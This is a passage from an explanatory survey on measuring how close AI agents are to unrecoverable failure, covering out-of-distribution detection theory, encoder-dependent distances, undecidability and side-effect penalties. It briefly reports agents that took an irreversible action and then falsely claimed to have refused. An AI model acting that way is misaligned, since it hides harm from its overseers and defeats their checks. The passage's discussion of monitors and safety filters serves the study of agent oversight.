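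Another approach is to treat everything unfamiliar as unsafe. Waghmare and Sufi put any tool call that their rules don't cover into the most irreversible class, so the agent has to ask for approval. If an assistant takes 200 actions a day and 5% are unfamiliar, its owner gets ten requests a day. If one unfamiliar action in 50 would do harm, the owner has to answer five days of requests, on average, to prevent one mistake. That may be worth it for a bank transfer, but an owner who gets too many requests may start approving them without reading them.

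*AgentAbstain* (2026) counts how often software agents act when they should have held back and how often they hold back when they should have acted. It also describes agents that took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. A test that checked only the agent's final message would record these as successful refusals.

### When a detector can recognise the unfamiliar

Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe works only if a detector can recognise them, and the detector usually has to learn from familiar examples alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no algorithm can do this in general. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's average error approaches that of the best available detector as the number of familiar examples grows, at a rate that holds for every combination of familiar and novel data under consideration.

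The simplest reason is that novel requests can look the same as familiar ones. Suppose a shop's agent has learned from equal numbers of two kinds of request, A and B. Half of novel requests look like B, perhaps because some fraudsters copy its wording exactly, and the other half look like C. If 10% of the requests the agent receives in use are novel, a detector that labels B as familiar misclassifies 5% of all requests, and one that labels B as novel misclassifies 45%. If 90% are novel, the two figures swap. The training data are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can choose the better label in both.

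Detection can fail even when familiar and novel inputs don't overlap. If a request differs from all 1,000 in the training data, the data can't show whether it is a rare request of a familiar kind or a novel one. For detectors built from ordinary neural networks, Fang and colleagues proved that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite but enormous. A colour image of just 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible versions. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a realistic amount of data would be enough.

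Fang and colleagues also found more useful conditions under which detection is learnable:

- There are only finitely many possible distributions of familiar data, and for each one a single detector comes close to the best result for every kind of novelty that might accompany it.
- The data are spread out without extreme peaks or gaps, and some available detector would make no errors.
- Familiar and novel inputs are always at least a certain distance apart.

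*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) analyses the distance condition in more detail. If familiar and novel inputs are always more than a distance τ apart, the paper's general procedure amounts to accepting every input within τ of a recorded example and rejecting the rest. This detector never accepts a novel input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the recordings cover more of the familiar region.

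If the familiar region has a known maximum size, an engineer can calculate in advance how many recordings will cover it, but the number can be enormous. If familiar inputs fill a region ten times as wide as τ in every direction, covering it takes roughly 100 recordings in two dimensions and 10²⁰ in twenty.

Garov and Chaudhuri also proved that detection is learnable without a gap between the two groups if they don't overlap and the density of either one changes smoothly. Assuming that the familiar inputs form a region without holes or dents is not enough alone. They suggest that detectors often work in practice because real data have some of these properties.

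The practical success may not carry over to the cases that matter most. Fang and colleagues distinguish novelty that is far from the training data, such as photographs of textures for a system trained on handwritten digits, from novelty that is near it, such as new kinds of everyday object for a system trained on others. They show that a system can learn to detect far novelty under suitable conditions, but near novelty may overlap with the familiar data, in which case the system may not be able to learn to detect it. A forged refund request is near novelty because it is designed to resemble a genuine one.

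In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang and colleagues extended the theory to a threshold-free measure of whether a detector ranks familiar inputs above novel ones. They found similar limits and again concluded that developers should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

### Distances between texts

A gap between familiar and novel inputs can be required only if someone can measure the distance between them. Engineers can measure a car's distance from a wall in metres, but texts and images have no such natural unit. Changing the instruction "Pay Ann Lee $100" to "Pay Anne Lee $100" adds only one letter but may send the money to a stranger. "Please transfer a hundred dollars to Ann Lee" shares few words with the original but has the same result.

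Software usually measures the distance after an encoder has turned each text into numbers, so the distance depends on the encoder. In this invented example, states X and Y differ from a known failure in wording and in who receives a payment. Encoder 2 gives the recipient three times as much weight as encoder 1.

| State | Difference in wording | Difference in recipient | Distance with encoder 1 | Distance with encoder 2 |
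|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

State Y is closer to the failure with encoder 1, and state X is closer with encoder 2. This is worse than rescaling a margin function, which changes the values but keeps their order. A supervisor with time to check only one of the two states would pick a different one depending on the encoder.

The best reply is to measure the margin in time or errors. In the invented online shop example, the staff had 20 hours to restore the addresses if the agent stopped at 14:00, and a different encoder would not change that.

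Counting errors takes more care because somebody has to decide what counts as one error. Suppose the shop can tolerate 99 wrong emails. An agent that sends each email with a separate command can make 99 mistakes, but an agent that sends all 4,000 with one command can't make any. Measuring time can mislead too, because an agent that works ten times as fast can do ten times as much damage before anyone looks. Neither unit helps with unlisted failures, because an engineer has to identify a failure before measuring how much time or how many errors remain until it happens.

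### One observation, several margins

An agent has to free up disk space and finds a large file called backup.zip. Deleting the file is harmless if another copy exists elsewhere, but a failure if this is the only copy. The agent's screen looks the same in both cases, so no calculation based on the screen alone can give the right margin for both.

In a footnote to their paper on a safety filter for software agents, Pandya and colleagues mention the problem that an agent's latent state may correspond to several real states. They then count the latent state as safe only if none of those real states is a failure. Their main equations assume a single real state to keep the presentation simple.

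If the agent assumes the worst, it protects the only copy but could never delete a backup, because its screen never proves that another copy exists. If it goes by the average outcome instead, and another copy exists in 95% of cases, it could destroy the only copy one time in 20.

Even the most cautious agent may have no safe action when it can't tell which situation it is in. Suppose an agent receives a request from a customer's account to erase all the customer's data by midnight. If the request is genuine, keeping the data breaks the law. If a thief has taken over the account, erasing the data destroys records that the customer needs. Each situation has a safe action, so both belong to the viability kernel of an agent that knows which one it is in, but no action is safe in both.

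An agent that cannot tell two situations apart may be able to find out which one it is in. If checking the request with the customer by phone takes two hours, the agent has to start by 22:00, so at 19:00 its margin is three hours in either situation. For the backup, listing the files on another server might resolve the uncertainty in a second. An engineer should therefore calculate the margin from everything the agent has observed and could still find out, not just its latest observation. Pandya and colleagues partly do this, because their latent state includes recent observations and actions. But if an early message no longer fits into the context, the agent may lose the ability to tell the two situations apart.

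Agents don't necessarily learn to ask the user when a request is unclear. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) tested small language models on new tasks where the user's intended contact was unclear, and none of the trained versions learned to ask.

### Recovery by whom, and at whose expense

If an agent publishes the shop's customer database and also damages the original, the shop has a margin of several hours in which it can restore its records from a backup, but the customers have no margin because they cannot get their privacy back. A single figure for the whole event would have to leave out either the shop or the customers.

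The chance of failure alone is a poor guide to when someone should step in. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) compares an agent that might open the wrong file with one that might email the wrong person. Both may be equally likely to fail, but only the first mistake is easy to reverse. The paper therefore defines the advantage of an intervention as

expected utility if someone intervenes − expected utility if the agent continues.

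Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of making a mistake, and a check that would prevent it takes two minutes. If opening the wrong file wastes one minute, the check saves an average of 0.1 minutes, so its advantage is −1.9 minutes. If sending the wrong email causes harm equivalent to 500 minutes of work, the check saves an average of 50 minutes, so its advantage is 48 minutes. This calculation requires a figure for the harm, and the sender and the person whose secret the email reveals may choose very different figures.

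Agreeing on the terms beforehand can settle such questions. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with insuring agents' actions, defines side effects relative to a contract that lists the external things that matter, such as accounts, databases and messages to third parties. An action has a side effect if it changes one of these, compared with a specified neutral action, and the agent alone cannot reverse the change within agreed limits on time and cost. For example, if cancelling a payment requires a manager's approval, the payment counts as a side effect even if the manager always agrees.

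This makes the margin well defined, but only for what the contract covers. Harm to anyone or anything the contract omits does not reduce the margin. The neutral action also needs a definition, which causes further problems, as the methods at the end of this section show.

In Waghmare and Sufi's review of their tool labels, some disagreements came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. Their rules classify a change by how easily the agent can undo it, without counting any notifications it triggers. If an agent moves a meeting by mistake and 40 people receive a message about it, the class depends only on whether the agent can move the meeting back. A reviewer who also considers the 40 people may choose a stricter class.

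A report is most useful when it gives a separate margin for each party, along with who would do the repair, by when, and how much work or money it would take. The entry for the shop's database might be "20 hours, three hours' work by our own staff", and the entry for a customer whose address has leaked might be "none".

### A boundary that moves

Suppose that at 14:00 a shop administrator cuts the storage period for backups from 24 hours to six. The backup from 10:00 now expires at 16:00, so the margin falls from 20 hours to two, although the agent has done nothing and the database has not changed.

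New abilities can also move the boundary. If an agent gets a tool for making payments and nothing else changes, the viability kernel cannot shrink, because the best possible policy could ignore the tool. But the agent's own policy may use the tool badly, so the set of states from which this agent stays safe can shrink even if the kernel grows.

The same tool can behave differently in different circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels classify a commit in Git, a system for tracking versions of files, as something the agent can fully undo. But in their tests, when the agent made the commit halfway through merging two versions, the documented way to undo it did not restore the unfinished merge. They also tie all their results to one dated version of their tool list, because the list keeps changing.

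Engineers can give each margin an expiry date and recalculate it whenever the model, its tools, its permissions or the backup rules change. They can also keep a reserve. If an administrator could cut the storage period to six hours at any time, the agent should rely on a margin of two hours at 14:00 instead of 20 hours. Comparing predictions with outcomes can reveal unannounced changes, as it did for the simulated car in the slippery zone, but only if those changes affect the agent's present actions.

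Frequent updates also make testing harder, because developers can count test runs of earlier versions as evidence about the new version only if they assume that it behaves much like the earlier ones. They could test that assumption by running both old and new versions on the same tasks, but the tasks would have to be able to trigger the kinds of failure that the update might introduce.

### Environments that can run any program

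The obstacles so far come from missing information. But even an engineer who knows the environment's complete rules and exact failure set, and can observe everything, can have no general way to decide which states are unrecoverable. This happens when the environment includes a computer that can run any program with unlimited memory.

The proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. Suppose someone claims to have a procedure that always decides whether a state is unrecoverable. They could then solve the halting problem as follows:

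1. Take any program P and any input x.
2. Build an environment in which a computer runs P on x, one instruction per time step, without affecting anything else.
3. Add a rule that the computer deletes the only copy of a file as soon as P stops. This deletion is the only failure.
4. Give the agent a single action, which is to wait.
5. Use the procedure to decide whether the starting state is unrecoverable.

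If the program P stops, the file is lost whatever the agent does, so the starting state is unrecoverable. If P runs forever, the file is safe. A procedure that could always decide whether a state is recoverable could therefore decide whether any program stops. Turing proved that no procedure can do this, so the recoverability procedure cannot exist. Because the agent has only one action, there is only one possible future, so the same proof shows that no procedure can always decide whether some continuation reaches failure.

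Unrecoverable states are easier to confirm than recoverable ones. If each state allows only finitely many actions and outcomes, and failure is unavoidable, then every path fails within some fixed number of steps, and an exhaustive search will eventually confirm this. If failure is avoidable, the search may run forever without confirming it. A safety filter has the harder task, because it must confirm that a state is still recoverable before it lets the agent continue.

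The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every program, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular program is harmless. A monitor can allow the programs it can prove safe and block the rest. This also treats the unfamiliar as unsafe and has the same drawback, since the monitor will block some harmless programs.

A time limit makes the problem decidable, because a computer can try every sequence of N actions to find out whether the agent can avoid failure for the next N steps. But with ten possible actions at each step, 30 steps give 10³⁰ sequences. A computer that checked a billion per second would need about 3 × 10¹³ years.

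A cleverer search can often skip most of the action sequences, but no known method is fast in every case. Suppose the agent sets n switches on or off, one at a time, and the computer then deletes the file unless the switches satisfy a given logical formula. The starting state is recoverable exactly when some setting of the switches satisfies the formula. Deciding whether such a setting exists is the satisfiability problem, and no known method solves it quickly for all formulas.

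The time limit also misses failures that happen later, so a program that deletes a file on day 31 passes a 30-day check. Limiting the computer's memory makes the question decidable without a time limit, but even 1,000 bits of memory can be in about 10³⁰¹ states.

For many agents, undecidability matters less than an incomplete list of failures. We can find out whether a command deletes a file without considering the halting problem. Undecidability becomes relevant when an agent writes and runs long programs, or installs software that nobody has examined.

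### Measures that need no list of failures

Some researchers have tried to avoid the list altogether by penalising an agent for reducing what it could still do. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward at each step:

total reward = task reward − β × d(s, s′),

where s is the present state, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures the difference, and β sets how much the penalty matters. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and a large enough task reward outweighs the penalty. Breaking a vase to save a few steps is not worth the penalty, because the agent could walk around it.

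Their measure, relative reachability, is

d(s, s′) = average over all states y of max{ R(s′, y) − R(s, y), 0 }.

In its simplest form, R(s, y) is the probability of ever reaching y from s if the agent acts optimally to get there. Suppose there are ten states, all reachable from the baseline. If the agent pushes a box into a corner and can then reach only four, the penalty is 0.6. If it pushes the box sideways and can still reach nine, the penalty is 0.1. A simpler measure, which checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline, assigns the maximum penalty to any irreversible step, so once the agent has broken one vase, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid breaking more.

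Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. They were concerned about mistakes such as a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers specified the wrong reward. Correcting the reward afterwards doesn't repair the equipment. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions and penalises changes in how well it could pursue each of them:

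d(s, s′) = average over auxiliary rewards r of | Vᵣ(s′) − Vᵣ(s) |,

where Vᵣ(s) is the most reward of type r that the agent could earn from s. Turner and colleagues found that this made agents cautious but still effective even when they generated the auxiliary rewards at random. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), explains that a mistake such as breaking equipment affects the agent's ability to pursue many different goals, so the designers don't have to guess the right one. The thesis describes the test environments as simple.

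Both methods depend heavily on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues used small grid worlds to show how a poor baseline gives the agent bad incentives.

| Baseline | Situation | What the agent has a reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | a person is about to eat sushi from a conveyor belt | take the sushi away, because eating it is irreversible |
| The world if the agent had never acted | the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls | rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt |
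| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | both of the above | neither of these |

In experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, the last baseline avoided both problems, but it needs a correction for delayed effects. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. They therefore compare two predicted futures in which the agent does nothing further, one with its latest action and one without.

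This correction assumes that doing nothing is harmless. Suppose an agent is driving around a bend, and the car would crash three steps after the agent stopped steering. Both predicted futures then end in a crash. If nothing the agent did earlier makes any difference after the crash, only the three steps before it contribute to the penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99, those steps carry 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, of the total weight, so an agent that damages a passenger's luggage would receive at most that fraction of the normal penalty.

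These measures also give the agent little reason to repair its mistakes. Relative reachability ignores improvements, so an agent gets no credit for fixing a broken machine. Attainable utility preservation, in the form above, penalises any change in ability, so the penalty for fixing the machine can be as large as the penalty for breaking it. Relative reachability also weights all states equally, including harmful ones. If an agent locks a medicine cabinet so that a child can't reach the pills, and cannot unlock it again, it is penalised for every state with an open cabinet, including those in which the child is poisoned.

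*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) concludes that the baseline, the measure of difference and the strength of the penalty are each hard to choose in practice. For an assistant that works with text, even the set of states or auxiliary rewards would have to come from an encoder, so the problem of defining distance comes up again. Both methods also come closer to measuring irreversibility than to measuring whether the agent can still avoid failure. An agent can lose many options and still be safe, or keep nearly all of them while it moves towards failure.

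Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, compare the value of an outcome with two reference values. The baseline value is what people could expect if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value is what they could expect from a course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as a random rearrangement of the environment. The orthogonal value is typically far lower, because people have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves.

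An outcome is more catastrophic the further performance falls from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value. If the two values are 100 and 0, an agent that leaves the world at 98 has done minor damage, such as knocking over a vase, while one that leaves it at 20 has undone 80% of the benefits. Marklund and colleagues chose this scale because comparing an agent with the best possible one doesn't distinguish disappointing results from disastrous ones, and the worst possible result is what a malicious agent would produce, rather than one with a slightly wrong goal.

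Instead of a list of failures, this definition requires the value of whole futures according to human preferences, which is at least as hard to write down. It also gives an average for a way of designing agents, calculated before deployment, so a monitor can't use it to measure how close a running agent is to catastrophe. An engineer could adapt it by checking whether the best future still available from the present state is above some chosen level, but the result would again be a safety value function, with a different margin.

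The scale also depends on how well the world would do without the agent. If the baseline value is 10, a loss of 8 points counts as 80%, the same as a loss of 80 points from a baseline of 100. The baseline can also fall because people rely on agents. If a hospital can no longer schedule operations without one, removing the agent would leave operations cancelled and patients untreated, so even a badly flawed schedule would count as an improvement.
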